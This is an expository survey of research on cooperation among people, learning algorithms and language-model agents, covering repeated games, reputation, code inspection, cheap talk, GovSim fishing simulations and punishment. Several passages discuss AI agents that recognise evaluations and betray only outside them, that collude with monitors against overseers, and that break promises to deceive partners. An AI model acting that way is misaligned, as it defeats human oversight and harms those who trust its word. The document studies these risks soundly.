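In *Algorithmic cooperation*, Kasberger and colleagues examined whether simple learning programs discover such strategies by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of its estimated long-run earnings from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the table after every round. In the main version, it remembers only the previous round. Each pair of programs trained together until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds in total.

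The temptation payoff was 50, the payoff for mutual defection was 25 and the sucker's payoff was 12. Kasberger and colleagues varied the reward for mutual cooperation, R, which set the threshold for δ at 0.72, 0.40 or 0.08. They compared the algorithms with people in earlier experiments and with 240 new participants. The table shows how often people and algorithms cooperated, with people listed first.

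| Continuation probability | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
| **0.75** | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0% | 68% / 31% |
| **0.90** | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| **0.95** | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

The threshold rules out cooperation only in the top left cell, but the algorithms also almost never cooperated in four other cells. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve cells, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people have a lifetime's experience of cooperating and can work out what a partner intends, whereas the algorithms start learning from scratch.

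The result depends partly on how much the algorithms explore at random. With far more exploration, they cooperated slightly more than people when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48, but their cooperation rate fell further below people's in most other combinations of δ and R.

People and algorithms also used different strategies to cooperate. When both δ and R were high, most people used tit-for-tat, grim trigger or a close variant. At the highest reward, more than half of the algorithms learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round. Two players using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a player who always defects can exploit it every other round.

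Cooperation fell sharply when the algorithms changed partners after each repeated game, as human players do in laboratory experiments. In groups of ten, it stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. CoopEval likewise found that repetition has much less effect on language models when partners vary.

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) finds that people and Q-learning programs cooperate under very similar conditions. The two studies are compatible, since cooperation mostly rises with δ and R for both people and programs, although people start from a higher level. Language models do not necessarily follow this pattern. An earlier version of Kasberger and colleagues' study included GPT-3.5, whose cooperation did not change with either δ or R, but that model is now several generations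 old.

People may also calculate more when they think their opponent does. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), people played the repeated game online against learning algorithms. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit than when it imitated humans.

### Reputation and the reasons for a refusal

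Reputation can replace repeated play with the same partner. Suppose that players meet someone new in each round of the donation game, where helping costs 1 and gives the other person 2. Players know with probability q what their partner did in the previous round, and they help unless they know that the partner refused to help someone. Refusing saves 1 now. It costs 2 in the next round if there is one, which has probability δ, and the new partner knows about the refusal. Helping is therefore worthwhile if 2δq is at least 1. If δ is 0.9, at least 56% of new partners must know about a refusal.

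This rule uses only first-order information, meaning what a person did, so refusing to help a known defector damages a player's record as much as refusing to help a cooperator. If reputation is valuable enough to make selfish players help cooperators, it also makes them help defectors, because they give up and gain the same amount either way. If everyone helps defectors, players lose nothing by defecting.

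Higher-order information solves this by including the circumstances, such as the reputation of the person who was refused help. Observers can then treat refusing a defector as justified, so a selfish player who does so saves 1 and loses nothing later. With only first-order information, a player who refuses by accident is refused in the next round, whoever refuses them also gets a bad record, and the refusals keep spreading. Higher-order information stops this chain after one justified refusal.

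The drawback is that observers must know much more. To judge a refusal, they need to know what the other person did before and whether that was justified too. If two observers disagree about one case, they may then disagree about every later case that depends on it.

AI agents can use reputations to influence people. Han and colleagues cite a simulation model in which agents trigger large-scale cooperation by directing their help towards people with good reputations. Booker and colleagues' discriminatory AI is similar but has perfect information.

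More of these agents would be needed if their information contained errors. If the AI misjudges each person with probability e, the extra income of cooperators shrinks by a factor of 1−2e. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the share of discriminatory AI needed to make cooperation profitable in a large population rises from 20% to 25% if the AI errs 10% of the time, and to 40% if it errs 25% of the time. However, a program with a fixed rule will keep refusing defectors even when this hurts its own record, which a selfish person would not do.

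An AI agent's reputation is harder to interpret. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so one copy's record is evidence about the others, but an update can make that evidence worthless. A company could also relaunch a badly behaved agent under a new name. If players cooperate with newcomers, an agent that can freely change its name can defect in every round and still receive cooperation. If players instead wait until newcomers have earned a good record, honest newcomers must at first help people who refuse to help them.

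### Inspecting an AI before trusting it

Inspection can work even in a single encounter, while repetition and reputation work only if someone can respond later. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage them. If the AI serves her honestly, she and the company make $25,000 each. But the company may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the $100,000 along with the $50,000 profit. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sealed test environment and see what it will do. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

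| | AI is honest | AI betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts without inspecting** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice inspects, then decides** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without inspection, the company would betray Alice if she trusted it, so she refuses and neither earns anything. Inspecting every time is not an equilibrium, because the company would then always be honest and Alice would do better to save the $7,000.

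In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides randomise. If the company betrays Alice with probability d, trusting it without inspection is worth 25 − 125d to her, and inspecting is worth 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when d is 7%. The company always gets 25 by being honest, and it gets 150 by betraying her if she doesn't inspect. It is therefore indifferent between honesty and betrayal when she trusts it without inspection one time in six and inspects otherwise.

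Alice then earns $16,250 on average and the company earns $25,000. In about 1.2% of cases, the company betrays her when she hasn't looked, and she loses her savings.

Making inspection cheaper doesn't change how often Alice inspects, because that frequency depends only on the company's payoffs. If inspection cost $1,000, she would still inspect five times in six, but the company would betray her only 1% of the time. If it cost more than $20,000, inspection would no longer be worthwhile for her.

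The game also has a bad equilibrium. If Alice thinks betrayal is more than 72% likely, she refuses without paying for an inspection. The company then has no chance to show that it is honest and no reason to be. Even so, Kovařík and colleagues prove that if distrust of the inspected player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough inspection creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any without inspection.

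If humanity and an AI are in a stag hunt and people are certain to inspect the AI, it does best to choose peace, because people will see this and choose peace too. Inspection does not help in a prisoner's dilemma such as Salib and Goldstein's state of nature, because each side does better by attacking even if it trusts the other to be peaceful. People who found that the AI was peaceful would therefore attack it, and a believable promise of peace from the AI would fail for the same reason.

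### Programs that read each other

Inspection can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if both players submit programs that can read each other. A program can then cooperate only if the other does. Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two players who both use it get 2 each. If one switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. But this equilibrium is fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if two people write slightly different versions of the program, the versions will defect against each other.

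A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two such programs cooperate with each other if their search limits are large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate would be true if it were provable. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it.

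Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this result by computer. They also showed that this cautious program exploits its mirror image, a trusting program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The two programs are identical apart from the names of the actions, so one must cooperate while the other defects. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, however long either program searches for a proof.

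Proofs may be impossible to find if the other program is a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that simulate each other. One such program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The simulated program may run another simulation, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and the chain ends. With ε at 5%, the chain has 19 simulations on average. A defector facing this program earns 1 + 2ε, compared with 2 for a cooperator, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most one half.

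This is the repeated-game threshold with 1−ε in place of δ. Kovarik and colleagues prove a general version in which both agents watch a simulation of their own game before acting, the simulated agents may watch another simulation, and so on. If each further simulation happens with probability p, the game has the same equilibria as a repeated game with continuation probability p. An agent cooperates because it may be in a simulation that the real players are watching. A single simulation isn't enough, because agents who have watched one know that they are real and have no reason to cooperate.

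Language models can already play such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after a program had scrambled all the names in the code.

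That accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose the other player cooperates only with programs it judges to be cooperative, and its judgments are correct with probability a. A cooperator then earns 2a on average and a defector 3−2a, so cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if a is at least 75%. But the strategies in the test came from a public library, and nobody had written them to deceive a reader.

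Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2 write a program in each of ten rounds, after reading the opponent's previous one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. In an evolutionary model based on the results, both the honest and the deceptive types were stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

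The programs inspected their opponents' code mostly in the first round. In later rounds, they relied more on the opponent's past behavior, and in the prisoner's dilemma they converged on simple variants of tit-for-tat. Transparency therefore doesn't guarantee honesty, and agents may have little use for it once they have a history of playing each other.

### When inspection makes matters worse

Some cooperation depends on one player being able to keep a secret from the other. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people can start a business that earns them 100 each, and one of them protects the profits with a password. The money is safe because the partner would be caught after a wrong guess. But if the partner could easily simulate the password's owner, they could learn the password and take everything. The owner would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so neither would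 earn the 100.

Inspection can also hurt the inspector. In the game of chicken, an AI that knows people will inspect it can commit itself to attacking, and people who see this do best to yield. In a similar example, the inspector's payoff falls from 2 to 1 even though inspection is free and voluntary. Making an AI more transparent could therefore strengthen its position if it is playing chicken with humanity.

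AI agents that can inspect each other may cooperate at the expense of people outside the game. Developers sometimes use one AI to monitor another, which works only if the monitor reports what it sees. Duclaux and colleagues model collusion between two AIs against their overseers as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. The researchers suggest limiting what such agents can find out about one another.

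### Can people and neural networks meet the conditions?

In their model of Alice and the company, Kovařík and colleagues assume that she tests the same AI that will later manage her money. They warn that a company could instead hand over fake code or change the program after the inspection. They also assume that the AI can't tell a test from real use.

The arrangement can fail even if that last assumption is only slightly wrong. Suppose the AI recognises a test with probability r, behaves honestly when it does, and otherwise betrays Alice. Even if she inspected every time, this strategy would earn the company 150r on average, compared with 25 from honesty, so it is more profitable when r is above one sixth. Alice would therefore have to refuse if the AI recognised one test in five.

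Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, seeing parts of the programs leaves the equilibrium outcomes the same as in the original game. Tests that show only how an AI responds to certain inputs leave it free to behave differently on all others. Such tests can deter betrayal only if the AI can't distinguish them from real use, which is a problem with AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

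Kovarik and colleagues argue that an undetectable simulation is possible in principle, because an AI receives all its information as data and a tester can supply the same data. The difficulty depends on the task. A program that only decides how much to donate to a charity, using numbers from a trusted third party, can't tell whether the donation is real. If it has to make the payment through an online bank, the tester must build a convincing copy of the bank. An AI with long-term plans and access to the internet would be much harder to fool.

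People can't submit their minds for inspection. This matters when an AI must decide whether to trust people, for example if they promise not to shut it down, but not in Alice's case, where only the AI has to show it can be trusted. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and national constitutions as programs of a kind, which an AI could read. But people can amend or ignore them after the AI has committed itself.

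## Communication before and during play

People and language models can both say what they intend to do, though people can't let others inspect their minds. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and no court or computer program holds the sender to it. Other players can therefore rely on such a promise only as far as the sender has reason to keep it.

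### When to believe a promise

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between selfish players, cheap talk should change nothing, because a player scores more by defecting, even if the partner keeps a promise to cooperate. The promise also carries no information, because players would make it whether they planned to cooperate or defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both kinds of player gain two points if the other cooperates: a defector gets 3 instead of 1, and a cooperator gets 2 instead of 0.

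In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player who promises to hunt stag does best by keeping the promise if the other hunter believes it. A player who intends to hunt hare has no reason to lie, because the other hunter's choice doesn't affect what the hare is worth.

Some stag hunts do give a player a reason to lie. In the game of deep dependence between humanity and an AI, an AI that has decided to attack does much better if people don't fight back, so it would promise peace just as a peaceful AI would. Talk can still help if the AI would attack only because it doubts people's intentions, since an AI that expects people to believe its promise does best by keeping it.

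If a repeated prisoner's dilemma is likely enough to continue, it resembles this second kind of stag hunt, so talk might help players settle on cooperation.

### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether talk has this effect when one player is an AI. Their 234 participants, at two British universities, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

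Cooperation can be an equilibrium here if that probability is at least 35%. A player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection does better with grim trigger if the partner is more than 27% likely to use it too. Against a partner using grim trigger, cooperating earns an average of 150 points over the whole game, while defecting earns 105. So a player who expects the partner to believe a promise to cooperate has good reason to keep it.

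Three groups played against GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI chatbot. One group couldn't chat with it, one chatted for up to three minutes before the first round of each game, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round. The table shows how often people cooperated and the strategies that best fit their choices.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
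|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants' cooperation** | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| **Always defect** | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| **Grim trigger** | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| **Always cooperate** | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| **Other strategies** | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

A single chat before play had nearly the whole effect of communication. In the first round of a game, 58% of people cooperated without chat and 92% cooperated after one chat. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round about 90% of the time or more with or without chat, so the change came from the people. Without chat, many of them defected against a partner that was likely to cooperate.

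People who couldn't chat also learned to cooperate more as they played. In the last three games, they cooperated 55% of the time, which narrowed the gap with those who could chat to about 29 percentage points.

The two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, which weakens the comparison. A difference between students at the two universities is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could explain much of the 8-point gap between AI and human partners. That smaller gap was only borderline statistically significant, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The safer conclusion is that people who could talk to the AI cooperated with it at least about as much as with a person. Since no human pairs played without chat, the experiment can't show whether talk removed a machine penalty or whether this game never had one.

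Continued conversation seems to raise cooperation more when both players are human. In a similar earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler with human pairs, cooperation rose from 79% with one chat to 90% with a chat before every round. But each action in that experiment had a 10% chance of appearing as its opposite, so partners had misunderstandings to clear up. Anwar and Georgalos's players always saw the true action, and their AI rarely did anything that needed explaining.

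### Who broke cooperation, and who kept their word

Cooperation broke down in 64% of the games without chat, 27% of those with one chat and 32% of those with a chat every round. People defected first in 99.6% of the breakdowns without chat, 82% of those with one chat and 95% of those with a chat every round.

When players chatted before every round, the most common estimated strategy was tit-for-tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the AI. Unconditional cooperation would be dangerous with a less cooperative agent, which could earn 37 points every round by defecting against someone who never retaliates. But the estimates can't establish that people would have tolerated repeated defection. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same behavior until somebody defects, and only about one round in six came after a defection when people chatted with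 the AI every round.

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they did next. When players promised to cooperate as long as their partner did, they kept their word in 94% of cases after a single chat and in 98% when they chatted every round. Threats were much less reliable. Players who chatted every round carried out only half of their threats against partners who then defected.

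The figures combine people's messages with the AI's, although Anwar and Georgalos present the result as a finding about the participants. In that group, 33% of all statements contained a threat, compared with 1.6% of people's statements, so GPT-5.2 must have made about 97% of the threats. It also made nearly all of the conditional promises. The result is therefore mostly about GPT-5.2, which reliably returned cooperation and bluffed about punishment half the time.

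Only 21% of people's statements to the AI before a game spelled out a rule, and only 3% did when they could chat every round. Messages between two people had a median length of two words. Apparently, players don't need to negotiate a strategy for talk to work, as long as each learns that the other intends to cooperate.

### Agents with different characters

Talk should matter less if players never meet again. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner in each round. They knew whether the partner was a person or a machine, and the two exchanged two rounds of messages before choosing. The researchers gave each AI agent one of three characters. Selfish agents pursued only their own payoff, cooperative agents aimed to help the human, and fair agents balanced their own interest against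 the common interest, giving slightly more weight to their own.

Cooperation was about as high with the fair agents as with human partners. It was about half a standard deviation lower with the cooperative agents, even though these always kept their promises, and about a full standard deviation lower with the selfish agents. People often agreed to cooperate with all three kinds of agent and often broke the agreement, though less often with the fair agents.

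People's beliefs about each other explain this better than the agents' skill with words, since participants rated the cooperative agents' messages as clearer and more courteous than the fair agents'. Those who met fair agents expected other participants to cooperate with them, even more than people in human pairs did. Those who met cooperative agents were divided between expecting others to return the kindness and expecting them to exploit it. These expectations were the strongest predictor of whether a person cooperated, but the researchers asked about them only after the games, so people may have been describing their own behaviour.

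The fair agents also broke some of their promises, and the researchers report that people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. This is weak evidence for building agents that sometimes lie, because nearly all of the pattern comes from comparing three characters that differed in many other ways, and the researchers did not vary promise-breaking by itself.

Every group in this experiment could talk, so the experiment doesn't measure how much talking helped. It does show that talking alone isn't enough to remove the machine penalty, because the selfish and cooperative agents also talked and still faced it. An agent does better if it is friendly but not easy to exploit. GPT-5.2 gave a similar impression in the repeated game, where its moves mostly matched tit-for-tat.

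### One word in a stag hunt

Communication can have an even larger effect between language models. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a three-round stag hunt. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If any model hunted hare, the stag hunters got nothing and each hare hunter got 3.

No agent hunted stag when they couldn't communicate. When each could first send the group a single non-binding word, 96.7% of choices were for the stag. In groups of two pairs of related models, the share rose from 52% to 100%.

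The silent agents' choice was reasonable. If a player thinks that each of the other three will hunt stag with probability q, independently of the others, hunting stag is worth 10q³ on average. That exceeds the safe payoff of 3 only if q is above 67%. At 50%, it is worth 1.25. Players in a group of four therefore need a lot of confidence in one another to hunt stag, and a one-word message from each member provided it.

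This game is close to ideal for cheap talk, because a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do and so gains nothing by misleading them. The instructions also helped by telling the agents that the aim of the message was to coordinate with the others for their own benefit, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents would have thought to use messages this way themselves.

Madmoun and Lahlou let agents talk in a four-player public goods game in which players could also pay to reduce each other's payoffs. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what players had, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128. They attribute the lower payoffs to agents becoming targets for exploitation and punishment after announcing that they would cooperate. With a multiplier of 4, talk raised contributions from 55% to 100%.

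The second result, in which talk produced full cooperation, is less impressive than it sounds because that version of the game was no longer a dilemma. In a group of four with a multiplier of 4, a player who contributes one token gets exactly one token back, so players lose nothing by contributing and have no conflict of interest.

### Fishing simulations

Much of the research on talking agents goes back to GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. If fewer than 5 tons of fish remain, the population collapses. Otherwise it doubles, up to 100 tons.

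If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock never shrinks and each catches 120 tons in a year, but if each takes 20 tons in the first month, they catch nothing after that. Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested never sustained the resource for a full year. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios.

Communication helped the better models, which overused the resource by about 22% without it. Most of their conversation was negotiation, and they usually agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable limit. But these agreements were vulnerable. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

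Many of these failures came from poor reasoning rather than greed, since even a selfish agent would prefer 120 tons to 20. Adding a sentence to the agents' memory about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount lengthened survival by four months on average. The models are more than two years old, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later used the same simulation, GovSim, without the discussions. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so when they have to divide something up, they all choose the same part. Trying to predict each other doesn't help much, because each agent predicts its own reasoning. The study instead gave every agent a public role and had it work out from the situation which share belonged to that role. The total gain was 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict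 each other. Agents can therefore coordinate without talking, at least when they think alike and can all see the same roles.

Other researchers gave the agents political institutions. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups did best when they elected a leader whose policy they followed. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents discussed rules for the fishery, wrote them as short programs and voted on them, but rejected rules that would have saved the group. Good proposals are evidently not enough when some members would lose by them. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a more extreme inequality, in which one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool.

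### Honest agents and deceivers

The agents in GovSim mostly meant what they said. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined what happens when some agents don't. Each agent was a copy of one small model, Gemma-3-12B, with one of three characters. Neutral agents maximised their own payoff, benevolent agents avoided deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents had instructions to mislead. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds, and each intended move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

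Messages helped honest agents recover from these accidents. Without them, two neutral agents could fall into the pattern that traps tit-for-tat players, where each defects in response to the other's last defection. In one game without messages, both ended up defecting every round. In a game with messages, an agent that was defecting wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both did so in the next round. After mutual defection, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation from 9% to 22%.

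Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. With messages, a deceptive agent earned 1.69 points per round against a neutral agent, less than the 2.33 that a neutral agent earned against another neutral agent. In an evolutionary model based on these payoffs, messaging eliminated deceptive agents, and benevolent agents most often took over. But their lead over neutral agents was tiny, and even with messages, benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only a third of rounds.

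The result reversed in a game with a shared benefit. Four agents each chose between harvesting apples and cleaning up pollution that would otherwise stop the apples growing. Harvesters kept the apples, and cleaners earned nothing that round. The table shows the results when one deceptive agent played with three honest ones.

| Points per round | Deceiver | Each honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| **With three benevolent agents, silent** | 3.76 | 2.14 |
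| **With three benevolent agents, talking** | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| **With three neutral agents, silent** | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| **With three neutral agents, talking** | 7.87 | 1.21 |

Communication roughly doubled the deceiver's income and cut everyone else's by more than a third. In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceiver had pledged to clean. The others responded by cleaning more, which produced more apples and raised the group's total income, but the deceiver's income rose by more than the total did.

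Honest agents in the prisoner's dilemma can punish a liar by defecting, but in this game, as in the public goods game, withholding help would also hurt the other honest agents. Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that communication amplifies an agent's existing disposition. They tested only one small model and its deceivers were instructed to deceive, so the results show what communication lets a liar do but don't measure how often agents lie without being told to.

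A program that searched the deceivers' private reasoning for telltale words did no better than chance at picking out false promises. Another program, which read the model's internal activations, separated the false promises from the honest ones perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were honest. People who can examine an agent's network may therefore be able to detect lies that the agent's partners can't.

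### Delayed reactions

A player can also gain by defecting if the other player is slow to notice. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two agents play a prisoner's dilemma continuously for 60 seconds. Each agent could change its action every second, but the change took effect and became visible to the other only after a fixed delay. The agents didn't exchange messages.

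Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, fell sharply with delays of 5 or 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds. Both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 showed this U-shaped pattern. Mutual defection stayed about the same throughout, so when mutual cooperation fell, exploitation rose, meaning one agent defected while the other cooperated.

With payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation, a five-second delay gives a defector at least ten extra points before retaliation can take effect. Some agents took advantage of this without being told to. One interpreted its partner's silence as patience and defected again. Longer delays increase the incentive to defect, but they also lengthen each cycle of defection and retaliation, so fewer cycles occur.

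The recovery may be partly due to the game lasting only a minute, which with a 20-second delay barely leaves time for a defection, a response and a response to that. The agents were also unusually forgiving, because the researchers had given them very agreeable personalities, and each delay was tested in only ten games. The drop at moderate delays has a clearer explanation and is more likely to occur in other settings. Agents that react within a second of each other gain little from a quick defection.

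### What decides whether agents tell the truth

How honest an agent is seems to depend more on the game than on the model. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents planned their move privately, announced a move to the group and then made their real choice. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcements in one game but did so 62% of the time in another. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15% to 97% across games.

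Both models were most truthful in the weakest-link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. An agent that promises high effort and then makes little lowers its own reward. GPT-5.2 was least truthful in the diner's dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill equally. An agent gains in this game if it orders an expensive meal while the others order cheap ones, so it has a reason to promise that it will order a cheap one too. When GPT-5.2 broke its word in this game, it had nearly always written in its private plan that it would.

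Agents can break their announcements without harming others. In the diner's dilemma, Llama-4-Maverick broke its announcements 98% of the time, but it did so by announcing an expensive meal and ordering a cheap one. Its groups earned 50% more than GPT-5.2's. Honest announcements also don't guarantee cooperation. In mixed groups, Claude and GPT-5.2 at first promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive meals they ordered. Their trust in each other's announcements rose, but their payoffs stayed at the level of mutual defection.

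Agents that believe what others say can do very badly among agents that break their word. One Llama agent in a group with four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, while each of the others earned 2.62. Llama ordered cheap meals when the others said they would, but they ordered expensive ones. Letting Llama speak last, after hearing everyone else, didn't help. The gap appeared in the first round and didn't close within ten rounds. Mixed groups had much smaller gaps in the weakest-link game, where nobody profits from another player's trust.

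*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which, in 57% of one-shot games, nine models broke public promises that the researchers had assigned to them. Some of these promises committed the model to a move that was bad for everyone. The result shows that models don't treat an announcement as binding merely because it is made in their name, but it doesn't measure how often they choose to deceive.

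Talk helps players coordinate when each would want to keep a promise that the others believed. It enables deception when a player can gain by breaking a promise that others believed, and they can't punish that player later. A person who plays repeatedly with the same agent can stop cooperating after the first lie, and most of the evidence that people and AI benefit from talking comes from games of this kind. People would lack that safeguard against an AI that could disable humanity in a single move, so its promise of peace would be credible only to those who already had reason to think it preferred peace.

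## Punishing defection

A player can aim a fine at a single free-rider, whereas withholding contributions hurts the whole group. Researchers call this costly punishment when the punisher must also pay to impose the fine.

### How large a fine has to be

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) describes a public goods game in groups of five, with a stake of €0.50 and a multiplier of 3.1. A contributor gets back €0.31 of their own €0.50 and loses €0.19. If all five contribute, each gains €1.05. After seeing who contributed, a player can pay €0.50 to take €1.00 from a free-rider.

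Suppose that four players contribute and one doesn't.

| Gain in one round | Nobody punishes | One contributor punishes | Two contributors punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free-rider** | €1.24 | €0.24 | −€0.76 |
| **Contributor who doesn't punish** | €0.74 | €0.74 | €0.74 |
| **Contributor who punishes** | – | €0.24 | €0.24 |

Without fines, the free-rider gets €1.24, which is €0.19 more than they would have got by contributing. A single fine leaves them €0.81 worse off than if they had contributed.

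In a group of n players with a multiplier of k, contributing an amount c costs the contributor c(1 − k/n). Contributing therefore pays if

expected fines > c(1 − k/n)

In this game, the threshold is €0.19, so one punisher with a fine of €0.20 would be enough. The threshold rises with group size but never exceeds c, the contribution.

Fines don't have to be certain, either. When GPT-5.2 threatened to stop cooperating with people who defected, it followed through only about half the time. An equally unreliable punisher would still impose an expected fine of €0.50 here, well above the threshold.

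### Why contributors leave punishing to others

The contributor who punishes ends the round with €0.50 less than the contributors who don't. If the game is played only once, a selfish player never punishes, because the contributions have already been made and the player gains nothing by paying the fee. Free-riders who realise this have no reason to fear a fine.

In a repeated game, a player can profit from punishing. If the fine turns the free-rider into a contributor, every other player gains €0.31 per round, so the punisher recovers the fee within two rounds. But the other contributors gain the same €0.31 without paying the fee, so each of them would rather let somebody else punish. Players who contribute but don't punish are called second-order free-riders.

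In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) note that the cost of punishing is a problem both when punishers are rare and when they are common. A lone punisher among four free-riders pays four fees and loses €2.19, while each free-rider loses only €0.69, so nobody has reason to copy the punisher. When punishers are common and everybody contributes, they have nobody to fine and earn the same as other contributors. Their share of the population can then shrink by chance until free-riding pays again. If free-riders appear, punishers pay to fine them and earn less than the other contributors.

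### Leaving the game

One solution is to let people stay out of the game for a small, safe income (€0.40 in the experiment). In a population of free-riders everyone gets nothing, so "loners" who stay out earn more, and their strategy spreads. The few people who still play then meet in small groups. In a group of three, a contribution of €0.50 returns slightly more than €0.50 to the contributor, so contributing pays even without fines. Contributors and punishers then become more common and groups grow, until a contribution again returns less than it cost the contributor.

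García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, report that this produces cycles in which punishers are the most common type in the long run. Loners can be few, but according to *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, cooperation depends on their being present.

This solution works only if the players can leave the interaction. A user can leave a shared online service that other people's AI agents are overloading, but humanity can't opt out of a conflict with an AI.

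### Paying for police

Players can also pay for punishment in advance. In pool punishment, each player may pay a tax of €0.50 before anyone knows who will contribute, and every free-rider then loses €1.00 per taxpayer. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* points out that the group can always see who hasn't paid the tax, because it is due even if nobody free-rides. The group can therefore fine non-payers too.

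If all five players contribute and pay the tax, each gains €0.55. A player who stops paying the tax saves €0.50 but loses €4.00 in fines, so the arrangement is stable. Without fines for non-payers, every player would do better to stop paying.

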